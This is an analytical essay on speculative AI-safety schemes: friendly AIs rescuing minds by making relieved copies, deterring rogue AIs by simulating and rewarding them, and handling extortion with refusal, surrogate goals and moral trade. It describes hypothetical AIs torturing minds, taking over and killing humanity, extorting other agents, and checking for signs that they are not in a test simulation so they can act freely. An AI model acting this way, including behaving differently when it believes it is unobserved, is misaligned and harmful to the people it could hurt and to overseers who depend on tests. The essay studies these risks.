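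These remedies suit an AI that affects only its own region. But in a coalition whose members treat their own choices as evidence about everyone else's, each choice is correlated with changes in infinitely many universes. Tarsney and Wilkinson regard actions with infinite predictable effects as a substantial unsolved problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a method that might eventually help. It uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that one can add and compare. Adding c units of value in one place raises the total by c, while adding c units to the density of value everywhere in space raises it by cω<sup>3</sup>, where ω is an infinite number. The work of a coalition spread throughout space would therefore count for infinitely more than the work of one member. But the method needs much more development before anyone could apply it to a realistic universe, and it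 too would score equally happy copies and strangers the same.

People sometimes care about a particular individual rather than a total. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) contrasts a donor who wants there to be more goldfinches in the universe with a father whose daughter is upset. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, the donor seems to have failed. The father may know that infinitely many identical girls are upset, but he can still comfort his daughter, which is all he wanted. A friendly AI that cared about one victim in this way would want her pain to stop. Creating happy people who remember her pain would achieve that only if those people were her.

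## Whether friendly AIs would prevail over malevolent ones

If creating relieved copies does rescue people, a malevolent AI could use the same method to harm them, by creating next moments for a happy person in which she is in agony. Turchin calls the resulting contest an "acausal multiverse-wide war against evil". The two sides couldn't reach each other, so they would fight only by making copies, each trying to control the larger share of a person's next moments.

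Turchin describes how a malevolent AI could torture every possible mind. It would build a machine that generates a random file, checks whether the file describes a mind, and then looks for the conditions that this mind would find most unpleasant. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, one such machine is enough, because every possible mind would be tortured in some branch. The AI could increase its victims' measure by filling its universe with these machines. Friendly AIs would use almost the same machine for rescues, and Turchin expects the side with more machines to win.

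He gives two reasons why malevolent AIs are unlikely to succeed, and thinks either would be enough. They may be unable to cooperate, perhaps because they are evil for different reasons, or their combined measure may be millions of times smaller than that of the friendly AIs.

### What a million-to-one advantage would achieve

Let M be the number of possible minds. For each moment of these minds' lives, suppose that friendly AIs make a total of F relieved copies and malevolent AIs make V copies in agony. If both sides spread their copies evenly, each mind has F/M relieved next moments and V/M in agony. The chance that a person's next moment is one of agony is then

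(V/M) / (V/M + F/M) = V / (V + F).

If F is a million times V, this chance is about one in a million. It is the same for a torture victim and for someone living happily, because on Turchin's premises only the number of next moments matters. A victim would therefore almost certainly be rescued, but could always be in agony again later. If an observer-moment lasts a tenth of a second, everyone would be in agony for a tenth of a second about once every 28 hours, or roughly 53 minutes in a century. Turchin accepts that malevolent AIs might steal people in this way, but expects friendly AIs to recover them almost immediately. The chance of 20 such moments in a row, or two seconds of agony, is one in 10<sup>120</sup>.

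Malevolent AIs don't have to cooperate to reach this share. If each tortures minds at random, their copies still add up to V. If V were as large as F, everyone would have an even chance of agony at every moment. Malevolent AIs' inability to cooperate therefore doesn't guarantee that friendly AIs would prevail, which depends on V being small.

The claim that malevolent AIs couldn't cooperate with each other is also doubtful. Turchin's main example of how a malevolent AI could arise is a reversed sign in a friendly AI's utility function. Such AIs would have nearly the same goal as each other if their makers had similar values, and they would reason just as friendly AIs do. If friendly AIs can cooperate across universes because they think alike, these AIs can too. Other malevolent AIs may have little in common, such as one that tortures people to extort resources and one that carries out a dead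 sadist's wishes.

### How rare malevolent AIs would have to be

Turchin assumes that alignment is solvable and that far more worlds solve it than produce malevolent AIs. He leaves out worlds where an indifferent AI painlessly kills everyone, so friendly AIs could be rare and still greatly outnumber malevolent ones. Suppose a billion civilisations each build a superintelligent AI. For friendly AIs to outnumber malevolent ones by a million to one, there could be at most 900 malevolent AIs if 900 million were friendly, and at most one if alignment were hard and only a million were friendly.

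If alignment is harder, friendly AIs will be rarer, but whether malevolent AIs will be rarer too depends on how they arise. An AI whose goals have a reversed sign comes from a project that had almost succeeded, so harder alignment would make such AIs rarer. But competition during training could produce a spiteful AI even if no project came close to succeeding. DiGiovanni reports that researchers commonly consider alignment a fundamentally difficult technical problem, and adds that even if failure is not the likely result, getting its probability close to zero would be very hard. Friendly AIs could have a million-to-one advantage only if attempts to build them very rarely produced malevolent ones. If one attempt in a thousand did, the advantage could not exceed about a thousand to one.

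Turchin also bases his argument that malevolent AIs are rare on the observation that we are not in hell, but by his own account this doesn't rule out half of all observers being in hell.

The number of friendly AIs also matters less than how much they devote to rescue. Malevolent AIs might use all their resources for torture, while friendly AIs have other uses for theirs. If each friendly AI devoted 1% of its resources to rescue, a million-to-one advantage in resources would become a 10,000-to-one advantage in copies.

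Indifferent AIs could reduce the friendly AIs' advantage much further. Suppose indifferent AIs are a thousand times as common as friendly ones and use a thousandth of their own computing power to run workers in agony. The number of suffering workers would then equal the number of relieved minds that the friendly AIs could create with all their computing power. Turchin's estimate leaves these workers out, but they would also lower a victim's chance of relief, which depends on how many of her next moments are painful, whatever the cause.

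### An attack on one victim

Turchin concedes that a malevolent AI might succeed if it used all the resources of its observable universe to torture one randomly chosen observer. The friendly AIs don't know whom it has chosen, so they have to spread their copies over everyone. If all V copies in agony are of one victim, the chance that her next moment is one of agony is

V / (V + F/M).

Suppose there are a trillion possible minds (M = 10<sup>12</sup>) and F is still a million times V. Each mind then gets F/M relieved copies, or a millionth of V, so the victim's chance of agony is about 0.999999. More generally, the malevolent side can account for most of one person's next moments whenever M is greater than F/V. A trillion is very low for M, since Turchin's own estimate of the number of possible minds has about a billion digits.

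Malevolent AIs could also divide their copies among several victims. The table keeps each side's total number of copies the same and changes only the number of people attacked.

| Number of people attacked | Chance of agony at the next moment for each of them | Average chance over all 10<sup>12</sup> possible people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 1 in 2 million |
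| 1 trillion (everyone) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The average person is safest when the attack targets a single victim, because almost all the copies in agony are then of someone who was already nearly certain to suffer, so they add little to anyone's risk. But every row has V moments of agony, so the three attacks are equally bad to someone who counts moments instead of people.

The victim of an attack on one person would expect to wait about 28 hours for a tenth of a second of relief, after which the agony would almost certainly return. Turchin's test for unbearable pain includes how long the pain lasts, so an attack on one person causes nearly endless unbearable pain, while an attack on everyone causes almost none. A malevolent AI that shared Turchin's view of pain would have a reason to choose few victims.

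Military planners and engineers face a similar problem when they have to defend many targets. They sometimes model it as a Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests and the side that commits more to a contest wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider a defender who must hold every target against an attacker who needs only one. The attacker's best strategy is to put everything into one target chosen at random. The defender then does only as well as it would in an ordinary contest against an enemy with n times the attacker's resources, where n is the number of targets. If the defender has X and the attacker has Y, and X is less than nY, the defender holds every target with probability

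X / (2nY).

With a million-to-one advantage and a trillion targets, the defender has one chance in two million of holding every target. If each side instead wants to win as many targets as possible, the defender loses only one in two million, which would still mean losing 500,000 people out of a trillion. The model differs from Turchin's war because the larger force wins a target outright instead of getting a share of it. But in both cases the same advantage looks very effective if friendly AIs want to keep losses low, and nearly useless if they are determined to lose nobody.

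### Whether malevolent AIs could choose a victim in secret

Malevolent AIs in different universes would have to choose the same person for their attacks to add up. Turchin argues that they can't do this secretly, because acausal deals are made without communication. Each AI has to work out what its partners will choose, and friendly AIs could work it out too.

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) analyses a puzzle that supports this argument. Three teammates and an opponent, the Devil, each say "heads" or "tails" at the same time. The team wins only if all four choices match, and the Devil knows the team's strategy. If the teammates agree in advance to say "heads", the Devil says "tails" and always wins. If each of them tosses a separate coin, they win one time in eight. If they all use one coin that the Devil can't see, they win half the time. They need a shared source of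 chance, hidden from the Devil, to surprise him and still agree with one another.

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) describes a similar restriction, under which teammates can plan together but must make their random choices separately. Malevolent AIs in different universes are more restricted, because they can't plan together either. If they reason their way to an obvious victim, such as the person who built them, friendly AIs can predict the choice. Giving that person a 99.9% chance of relief would take about 1,000V copies, only a thousandth of the friendly AIs' resources in the example. If the malevolent AIs instead choose at random, they will rarely agree. Two of them choosing independently from a trillion people would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of picking the same person.

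Even partial sharing helps a team. Brice and colleagues show that the team in the puzzle can win about 28% of the time when each pair of teammates shares a coin or die but all three have none in common. Quantum branches would not help malevolent AIs concentrate their attacks on one victim overall. If one of them chose a victim with a quantum generator and remembered the result, its successors in all later branches would know whom to attack. But the generator would also produce every other result in other branches, where the successors would attack other people, so the attacks as a whole would fall equally on everyone.

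This also weakens the attack that Turchin concedes. An AI that puts its whole universe into torturing one random person can dominate her future only if malevolent AIs are few compared with possible people. Turchin assumes that everything possible exists, which guarantees that there are victims. But it also means that for every AI that chooses her, others choose everybody else, so a random attack doesn't dominate her future, and the result is the last row of the table, not the first.

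This defence gives no protection if malevolent AIs tend to prefer certain victims and friendly AIs fail to predict which ones. For example, AIs with the same fault might all hate the same kind of person. Indifferent AIs could also concentrate suffering unintentionally if they all ran copies of the same efficient worker. Friendly AIs would then have to understand the other AIs well enough to know which minds were in most danger. Turchin is unsure whether they would need to model every possible malevolent AI or only the possible victims. Modelling only the victims is enough if malevolent AIs target everyone equally, but not if they target some people more than others. A detailed model of a malevolent AI at work might also contain victims who suffer.

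### What the campaign would cost

Turchin admits that fighting malevolent AIs would use almost all the resources of the observable universe. The friendly AIs would convert most of the matter they could reach into computers. Each side gains by controlling more observer-moments, so both have reason to keep building computers. Turchin also expects them to look for ways to give each mind more measure, and calls the result an "anthropic monster". The name refers to the utility monster, an imaginary being that gets so much happiness from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

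Using all this matter would prevent alien civilisations that might otherwise have appeared. Whether that is a loss depends partly on what they would have done. DiGiovanni points out that if other civilisations care less than humans about preventing s-risks, settling space before they do could reduce suffering. But he also warns that hostile encounters between civilisations could cause suffering. A friendly AI would have to make this judgement about beings that don't exist yet, and it would have a motive to judge in its own favour because its campaign needs every star.

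The resources used for rescue could instead go to creating people who are happier from the start, or to something we can't yet imagine. But the rescued people would go on to live happy lives, so the only loss is the difference between their lives and the best lives the same computers could support. Computers that give victims more relieved moments also can't be used to extend the lives of people who are already safe, so a friendly AI with limited resources has to choose between longer lives for those people and a better chance of rescue for victims.

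Mistakes could do much more harm. Turchin cites Yudkowsky's warning about designs that come close to the worst outcomes, and accepts that an error in the rescue could cause the suffering it is meant to prevent. The danger is unusually direct because a rescue machine and a torture machine differ mainly in what they do with a mind once they have found it. A friendly AI might also misunderstand happiness. Turchin mentions the old example of an AI that fills the universe with pictures of smiling faces instead of making anyone happy.

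He therefore advises against making an AI carry out this plan before it is superintelligent and has proved its benevolence, so that it can decide for itself whether the plan is good. Yet he also wants the goals of any AI that comes to govern the world to include the idea of preventing s-risks and curing past suffering. These recommendations are compatible only if the AI's makers can give it a concern for victims without specifying how it should help them. A reversed sign in the AI's goals would turn that same concern into a wish to hurt them.

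Turchin also acknowledges that the friendly AIs might lose. If they do, they will have made few rescues with matter they could have used to do other good things.

### Whether later rescue makes prevention less urgent

Turchin thinks deleting one's personal data offers no protection against an AI that recreates all possible minds. He recommends investing in friendly AI rather than deleting data or waiting for rescue. But if victims will almost certainly escape within a second, preventing their torture might seem less important.

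The possibility of rescue makes preventing an s-risk less valuable, by an amount that depends on the probability r that the rescue works. If a working rescue would remove practically all the harm, prevention is worth 1 − r times what it would be worth if rescue were impossible. Turchin's range of 10–50% for r would leave prevention with 50–90% of its value, and r is lower if the friendly AIs might also lose the war or decline to fight it. Someone who measures harm by the number of moments of agony would not reduce the value of prevention at all, since a rescue does not remove any of those moments.

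Relying on rescue could also make it less likely. If every civilisation expects others to rescue it and becomes careless, there will be fewer friendly AIs and more malevolent ones. Suppose this reduced the friendly AIs' advantage from a million-to-one to a thousand-to-one. If the malevolent AIs spread their attacks evenly across everyone, each person would then suffer a tenth of a second of agony every 100 seconds on average, instead of every 28 hours. People who accept the case for acausal cooperation have a special reason to avoid such carelessness, because they regard their own choices as evidence of what similar people do elsewhere.

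### Whether rescuers would exist where they are needed

Turchin's conclusion that s-risks give no reason to stop technological progress resembles the argument that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that it can correct its mistakes later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that a future heading for an s-risk is unlikely to contain people with the power and the will to prevent it, because a future with such people would probably not be heading there.

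The essay quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, which would make worse decisions than we would. It also quotes Gloor, who observes that if careful altruists control the future, most bad outcomes have already been avoided. He worries more about events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return. But he sees some value in leaving decisions to our descendants, partly because discoveries about infinite ethics or anthropic reasoning could change how we think about these risks. A sound version of Turchin's method would be such a discovery, but only a civilisation that still cared about victims would use it.

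Turchin's plan avoids the simplest form of this objection because the rescuers don't have to live in the victim's universe. A world under a malevolent AI may contain nobody who can help, while friendly AIs exist elsewhere. But civilisations in different universes may face the same obstacles. If alignment is extremely hard or competition usually rewards recklessness, the same is probably true in most places where anyone builds AI. The conditions that make malevolent or careless AIs common would then also make friendly ones scarce throughout the multiverse.

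Suppose, for illustration, that we think it equally likely that friendly AIs have a million-to-one advantage and that the two sides are evenly matched. The average advantage is about 500,000 to one, which sounds reassuring. But the chance that a person's next moment is one of agony is

½ × 1/1,000,001 + ½ × ½ ≈ 25%.

Nearly all of the expected suffering comes from the case in which friendly and malevolent AIs are evenly matched. An estimate of the friendly AIs' typical strength is therefore of little use for judging how much suffering to expect, because most of the suffering occurs if the estimate is wrong.

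Even a reliable rescue wouldn't show that AI development should continue at its present speed. Suppose a friendly AI could use its resources for ten billion years. A century's delay would use up about one part in a hundred million of that time. If the delay raised the probability of friendly AI from 50% to 51%, it would increase the expected resources available for rescue by about 2%. By Turchin's standard, the delay would be well worth it. DiGiovanni gives a reason to think that slowing a race could help, since developers who compete to build the first general AI have less incentive to guard against unlikely disasters. But a delay could do harm if only the more careful developers observed it. The pace of development matters to the war because of its effect on the proportion of friendly to malevolent AIs, and the possibility of rescue doesn't settle what that effect would be.

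## Deterring or paying AIs in other universes not to cause suffering

Creating relieved copies of suffering beings doesn't remove any of the original suffering. Friendly AIs would achieve more if they could give an AI in another universe a reason not to cause suffering at all. They can't send it an offer or a threat, but it may infer that friendly AIs elsewhere simulate AIs like itself, and that it could be in one of those simulations. If the friendly AIs reward restraint or punish cruelty in the simulations, an AI that can't tell whether it is simulated has a reason not to cause suffering, even if it is actually in a universe they can't affect.

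### From Nelson's promise to Turchin's message

Rolf Nelson proposed this kind of deterrence in 2007, as Turchin (2021) describes in *Message to Any Future AI*. Nelson imagined one future in which people build a friendly AI and another in which a rogue AI takes over. He promised that in the friendly future he would have the friendly AI simulate the rogue one and switch it off if it destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that knew about this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the simulated one. Nelson claimed only a low but non-zero probability of success.

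He also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have been most effective to make in 2007, and then act as if he had made it. A rogue AI would therefore have to consider the best offer anyone could have made, even if nobody had written it down.

*Things that could go wrong*, a 2007 blog post, calls the idea a possible last line of defence because so much could go wrong with it. The same blog also discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, but isn't entirely comfortable with that conclusion. The blogger doubts that Elga himself would surrender.

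Turchin addresses his message directly to the AI because he expects any self-improving AI to read what people have written about AI. He wants a friendly AI with a galaxy's resources to simulate every plausible kind of rogue AI so many times that the copies outnumber the real ones. This friendly AI wouldn't have to be on Earth, so a rogue AI couldn't dismiss the possibility because humanity had failed to build one. Turchin expects the friendly AI to win because it cares more about the result. Human wellbeing is its main goal, while a rogue AI could look after humans with a millionth of its resources.

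In the discussion of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, Turchin combined deterrence with his rescue plan. He hoped that fewer AIs would torture anyone if they knew they would lose their victims and be punished. A reader replied that unfriendly AIs could have so many goals that no general strategy for deterring them makes sense yet. Turchin thought a friendly AI could predict the main types of unfriendly AI by simulating the worlds where they were likely to arise.

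Punishment is an odd way to prevent suffering because it can cause suffering too. Turchin warns in his message that an AI that fails the test may go to its own "personal hell", the worst outcome according to its goals. For an AI that wants to make paperclips, that might only mean a world without paperclips. But if the AI could suffer, the friendly AIs would be torturing simulated minds to stop the torture of others.

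### What restraint would cost

Let s be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a friendly AI's simulation. If it is, restraint earns it a reward R in the world outside, and the harmful act earns it nothing there. If it isn't, the harmful act gains it g. Both R and g are fractions of one universe's resources. Restraint is better on average if

sR > (1 − s)g.

Suppose s is 0.01. An indifferent AI that would save a thousandth of its universe's resources by using workers that suffer (g = 0.001) will use painless ones if R is more than 0.099, about a tenth of a universe. An AI that wants suffering for its own sake would give up everything it could do with its universe (g = 1), so R would have to be more than 99 universes.

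Turchin estimates that s is at least 0.5% by multiplying three rough guesses: a 50% probability that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% probability that the simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10% probability that the test is about how it treats its creators. Since kindness to humans would use at most a millionth of the AI's resources, he concludes that the AI would gain at least 5,000 times what it gave up.

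That figure assumes that failing the test would cost the AI a whole universe. Donald Hobson objected to an early version of the message, arguing that an AI that only values results in the real world has nothing to lose in a simulation, so it will act as if its world is real even if it suspects otherwise. Turchin answered that other AIs might be watching in the real world and might refuse to deal with an AI that had betrayed its makers. His answer doesn't help with an AI that no friendly AI can observe. Payment outside the simulation is a better answer, because the simulated AI's choice then has consequences in the real world.

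Running more simulations increases s, which reduces the reward that each simulated AI needs. But it also increases the number of rewards. If s matches the actual proportions, there are s/(1 − s) simulated AIs for every real one, so the total payment for each real AI is

R × s/(1 − s) > g.

| What the AI gives up | Reward needed if s = 0.01 | Reward needed if s = 0.5 | Total payment for each real AI |
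|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper workers that suffer (g = 0.001) | more than 0.099 | more than 0.001 | more than 0.001 |
| A universe full of suffering that it values (g = 1) | more than 99 | more than 1 | more than 1 |

For an AI that cares about its total resources, no number of simulations can make restraint worth the resources it gives up. Running the simulations also uses resources.

By this measure, preventing incidental suffering seems to take few resources, but the total depends on how many AIs the friendly ones would have to pay. Suppose indifferent AIs were a thousand times as common as friendly ones. If each gave up a thousandth of a universe's resources by not using workers that suffer, compensating them would use up everything the friendly AIs had. If each gave up only a millionth, it would take just 0.1% of the friendly AIs' resources. Nobody knows how much an AI would save by using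 workers that suffer.

It is harder to bargain with an AI that values suffering for its own sake. If friendly AIs really had a million times the resources of malevolent ones, they could give each malevolent AI a whole universe in exchange for not causing suffering. But an AI that wanted only suffering would accept nothing else in exchange. It would also demand more suffering than it gave up, so the friendly AIs would create more suffering than they prevented.

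### Whether an AI would accept payment

The most detailed plan for payment aims to save human lives, not to prevent suffering. Matolcsi (2024) proposes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if humanity builds a friendly AI and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. An AI that takes over one of these societies passes the test if it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs, leaves the humans alone, and changes its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

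An AI that passes gets ten real planets, provided it doesn't torture anyone there. One that fails may get only a computer to run on. A real AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth, so the offer is worth taking if 10s > 1 − s, that is, if s is more than 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that only wanted to survive or to finish a limited task might settle for much less, because an extra planet would be of little use to it.

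Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, who had argued that clever reasoning about decisions won't save humanity from an unaligned AI. Soares doubts that an AI would mistake a simulation run on today's computers for reality. He also argues that nobody can get half a universe from an AI by offering it less than half, and that a capable AI would ignore threats. Matolcsi accepts the first two points and agrees that the third may be right, but thinks his proposal avoids all three. It relies on a future civilisation's far better simulations, asks the AI for one planet in return for ten, and makes no threats. He also admits that the proposal doesn't really fool the AI, because people in worlds that succeed give up resources to protect people in worlds that fail.

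Soares's main objection is that the worlds where humanity succeeds may be too rare to offer AIs enough in exchange. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, humanity may succeed in some branches and fail in others. A 20% chance of success doesn't imply that 20% of the branches succeed, because the outcome may already be nearly certain, even if we don't know which it is. If humanity in a failing world would have needed 75 lucky quantum coin tosses to succeed, the successful branches have only 2<sup>−75</sup> of the total weight. Soares estimates that these branches could then barely buy a single star for the others, even if they spent everything they had.

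A coalition against suffering would run out of resources after far fewer unlucky tosses than Matolcsi's trade, which involves only one planet, a tiny part of a universe. If the coalition had to give each AI a thousandth of a universe, ten unlucky tosses would be enough, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

Matolcsi replies that the relevant branches could have separated from ours years or decades ago. Small accidents affect who is born, who falls ill and which laws pass, so he finds odds of 2<sup>−75</sup> implausible. He adds that if the outcome were so close to fixed, Soares could do more good by giving away mosquito nets than by working on AI safety. Soares answers that people should act for the worlds where their choices matter, and agrees that the odds improve the further back the branches separated. But he thinks that people in branches that separated long ago would have many other failed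 civilisations to save and might care less about ours.

James Faville, a researcher on s-risks, thinks odds like 2<sup>−75</sup> wouldn't matter to many of the AIs that could take part. An AI could agree to trade with any friendly AI that might have existed, and discount the friendly AI's promises only by the probability that somebody would build it. If that probability were 15%, a promise of 100 planets would be worth 15. People buy insurance for the same reason, although most will never make a claim. But an AI that trades mainly to avoid a bad result may prefer partners that certainly exist.

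Soares also argued that the successful worlds couldn't tell which AIs had really taken over elsewhere, so they would waste most of their payments on AIs that existed nowhere. While the two were negotiating the terms of a bet, Matolcsi convinced him that this objection fails. As long as simulated AIs have the same mix of goals as real ones, an AI with any of those goals can expect to gain from the arrangement, even if nobody has identified that particular AI. Turchin's example of the two Bobs, who each recreate a friend at random, depends on similar reasoning.

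Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, because most histories that a simulator considered plausible might never have occurred anywhere. An AI whose world exactly matched a real one would then have good reason to think it wasn't in a simulation.

Soares still expects such trades to lead to a strange future rather than a good one. He thinks the most likely buyers of humans, or of recordings of their minds, are aliens in our own universe, who might want them for purposes unrelated to kindness. Such a market could make s-risks worse, because a cruel buyer could outbid a kind one.

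Faville gives a 30% chance that an insurance trade would save humanity to a substantial extent if an unaligned AI took over and there were no cheaper way to survive. He doesn't derive this figure from a model. It covers only survival, so it is little help in judging whether payment could prevent suffering among an AI's workers.

### Whether the friendly AIs would keep their promise

An AI has no reason to accept an offer that nobody will honour. Matolcsi admits that once he is safe, he might lose interest in giving up ten planets to save one in another branch. He therefore wants to commit himself now, while he is still afraid. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his adult earnings on comic books, which the adult won't do unless he still likes comics. Another feared that binding commitments about acausal deals could be dangerous, and advised Matolcsi to promise only to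 think the matter over.

An unaligned AI could also use simulations. After taking over, it could simulate its younger self many times in worlds where nobody rewards restraint, so that the younger AI would think it unlikely that it was in a friendly simulation. An AI that cared about its total resources would ignore these extra simulations, because they don't change how much it would be rewarded for restraint. But an AI that judged its situation by counting copies might take them into account. This is also why Matolcsi wants many simulations, which might persuade an AI that doesn't accept acausal reasoning. In a simulation, unlike in purely acausal trade, the AI's restraint would directly cause its reward, so even an AI that followed causal decision theory could accept the offer.

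### Why kind simulators may be easy to recognise

Matolcsi wants everyone inside the simulations to end up glad to have existed. The simulated humans could be unfeeling imitations or willing actors, or they could receive a happy afterlife. He would keep this rule despite seeing one weakness in it. An AI that was always miserable and could never become glad to exist would realise that kind simulators wouldn't have created it, and could then conclude that its world was real and that it was free to kill everyone.

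This weakness is worse in a scheme against suffering, because a malevolent AI could look for suffering that kind simulators would never allow. If it tortured someone to see whether anybody stepped in, it would already have failed the test and lost its reward. But it could safely examine suffering that existed before it took over. If it found that animals in factory farms really felt pain, it would have some evidence that no friendly AI was simulating its world.

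The friendly AIs could fill their simulations with minds that really suffer, but then they would cause some of the harm they wanted to prevent. To make s equal to one half, they would need one simulated world for every real one. This would double whatever suffering came before the AI's choice, even if they stopped every simulated AI before it hurt anyone. They could instead use imitations that a superintelligent AI can't tell from minds that feel. Whether that is possible depends on what consciousness is.

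Checking for restraint would also be harder than in Matolcsi's plan. His simulators only have to see whether humans are alive and free. A coalition against suffering would have to judge whether an AI's workers felt pain, and would need the AI to judge this the same way. An AI might believe that its workers felt no pain and still fail the coalition's check.

### When hatred of suffering attracts threats

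A friendly AI that rewards others for not causing suffering gives them a reason to plan to cause it. Even a paperclip-making AI whose most efficient workers can't feel pain could commit itself to torturing minds unless friendly AIs elsewhere make paperclips in their own universes.

Compensating an AI for not using workers that suffer is a trade if the AI would have used them even without the prospect of compensation, because it gives something up by stopping. It is extortion if the AI plans the suffering only to get compensated. A sensible policy would therefore compensate an AI for what it would have gained if no one else had cared about suffering. Friendly AIs would have to estimate that gain for AIs that they can't observe and that have a strong incentive to seem worse than they are.

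A friendly AI is partly protected from extortion by AIs in other universes, because an extortionist there can't send its demand or see whether the friendly AI has complied. It has to predict the response instead. The friendly AI also has to realise that the extortionist might exist. If it never thought about malevolent AIs in other universes, nobody could gain by threatening it. But Turchin's coalition has to predict whom those AIs might hurt, and it has to know what they want before it can promise to reward restraint. The knowledge it needs for rescue and deterrence therefore makes it easier to extort.

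It is unclear whether agents who hate suffering reduce s-risks overall. In their own universes, they would build workers that can't feel pain, help wild animals and stop sadists. They might also offer AIs in other universes something in return for not causing suffering. But their hatred of suffering gives other agents a reason to threaten to cause it.

A simple calculation shows what matters most. Let B be the suffering that a friendly AI prevents, T the suffering that an extortionist would cause if its demand failed, and e the probability that this happens. The friendly AI's existence reduces total suffering only if

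B > eT.

T could be much larger than B, because a factory's workers suffer only as much as the work requires, whereas an extortionist wants to create something its target can't bear. If T were a thousand times B, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failed threat would cancel all the good the friendly AI did. A failed threat only adds suffering if the extortionist wouldn't have caused that suffering anyway.

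Most of the danger may come from agents that hate suffering but are still weak. Extortionists can target them, and they can neither protect themselves nor prevent much suffering elsewhere. A mature friendly AI might avoid threats that would defeat a less capable one, so the balance of benefit to harm could improve as it learned. A successful threat is also bad, even though nobody is tortured, because it takes resources the friendly AI would have used to do good and encourages others to make threats.

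### Refusing to give in

The simplest defence is to refuse every threat. If an AI demands 1% of a friendly AI's universe and knows that it will get nothing, it has no reason to prepare the torture.

Refusal needn't even be certain. Let y be the probability that the friendly AI gives in, d the amount demanded and c the cost to the extortionist of carrying out a failed threat. Making the threat is worthwhile only if

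yd > (1 − y)c.

If d is 1% of a universe and c is 0.1%, a demand is worth making only if y is more than 1/11. Such demands would therefore not be worth making to a friendly AI that refused 95% of them. But if carrying out the threat took only 0.01% of a universe, they would be worth making whenever y was more than about 1%.

But an extortionist can make the same kind of commitment. Faville points out that a target gains by refusing whatever the other side does, because this discourages threats. An extortionist likewise gains by threatening whatever the target does, because this encourages the target to give in. If both commit themselves in this way, the target refuses, the extortionist carries out its threat, and the victims suffer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that intelligence may not prevent this, because each side may have chosen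 the strategy that looked best at the time.

A friendly AI could refuse more often if the extortionist had predicted its answer before deciding to make the threat, and less often if the extortionist would have made the threat anyway. An extortionist could respond by not predicting the answer, or by pretending it hadn't. Faville says that targets might gain an advantage by working together, but that other factors could favour extortionists. He isn't convinced that superintelligent AIs would simply solve the problem, so he thinks people should work on it now.

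Refusal also weakens deterrence. Malevolent AIs can ignore Turchin's threat to punish them for the same reason that friendly AIs can ignore threats of torture. A malevolent AI could commit to ignoring such threats before it learned anything about the outside world, so any friendly AI that simulated it would find that punishment wouldn't change its behavior. This is less of a problem for rewards, because an AI has no reason to commit to ignoring offers that benefit it.

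### Making a failed threat harmless

If threats can't be prevented, friendly AIs might still keep them from hurting anyone. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless for others to threaten instead of what it really cares about.

Suppose a friendly AI commits itself to responding to threats to make a certain kind of worthless metal disc exactly as it would to threats of torture. An extortionist demands 10 units of resources and would otherwise cause suffering that the friendly AI rates at −100. The friendly AI gives in 90% of the time. Without the surrogate goal, it loses an average of

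0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.

With the surrogate goal, the extortionist threatens to make discs instead. It still receives 9 units on average, but if its demand fails, it produces scrap metal. By its original values, the friendly AI loses only 9 units, and nobody is tortured.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, since it leaves neither side worse off. In another example, the two sides would agree that if the extortionist's demand fails, it will run a simulation of torture in which nobody feels anything. The friendly AI would agree to treat this simulation as if it were real, so both sides would bargain exactly as before.

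The friendly AI has to take the surrogate as seriously as the suffering it replaces. Once the extortionist has switched to threatening to make discs, the friendly AI would do better by its original values to ignore the threat and save the 10 units. An extortionist that expected this would go back to threatening torture. If the friendly AI gave in more readily to threats of discs than of torture, it would attract more demands. Discs might also take far fewer resources to make than torture. This would reduce c and make more threats worthwhile for extortionists, so the friendly AI could lose more resources even as the suffering fell.

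Yudkowsky's decoy against sign errors has a similar design, but his AI would want to delete the decoy. An AI with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it, since the goal protects something the AI values. Its makers would still need to limit the goal to threats, or the AI might waste resources preventing harmless discs from existing.

In separate universes, the extortionist also has to work out that the friendly AI has a surrogate goal and what it is. Two friendly AIs might choose different objects, and an extortionist that expected the wrong one would gain nothing by threatening to make it. The object would have to be obvious enough for AIs to choose it without contact, but not so useful that they would make it anyway. An AI that wants the suffering itself may use a threat to get resources, but if the threat fails, it would rather torture someone than make any surrogate object.

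### Trading with an AI that has cruel goals

Moral trade is an exchange between agents with different values that leaves each better off by its own standards. It can work even if one agent wants something cruel, as long as it also wants other things. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves hunting foxes. Instead of giving it ten planets with real foxes, a friendly civilisation could offer it 30 planets with robot foxes that feel nothing. The AI finds the robots less authentic but still enjoys the hunt, so it may prefer the larger offer.

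Suppose the AI values a planet with real foxes at 1 and a planet with robot foxes at v. It will accept 30 planets with robot foxes in place of ten with real foxes if 30v > 10, so v must be more than one third. If v were 0.01, replacing the ten planets would take more than 1,000 with robot foxes. If the AI enjoyed only the foxes' terror, v would be zero and no number of planets with robot foxes would be enough.

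Matolcsi accepts that some AIs may want things that no acceptable deal could replace, and that such an AI might destroy Earth even if it thought it was in a simulation. Nor could an AI that cares only about increasing suffering make a deal with one that cares only about reducing it, because any exchange that pleases one displeases the other.
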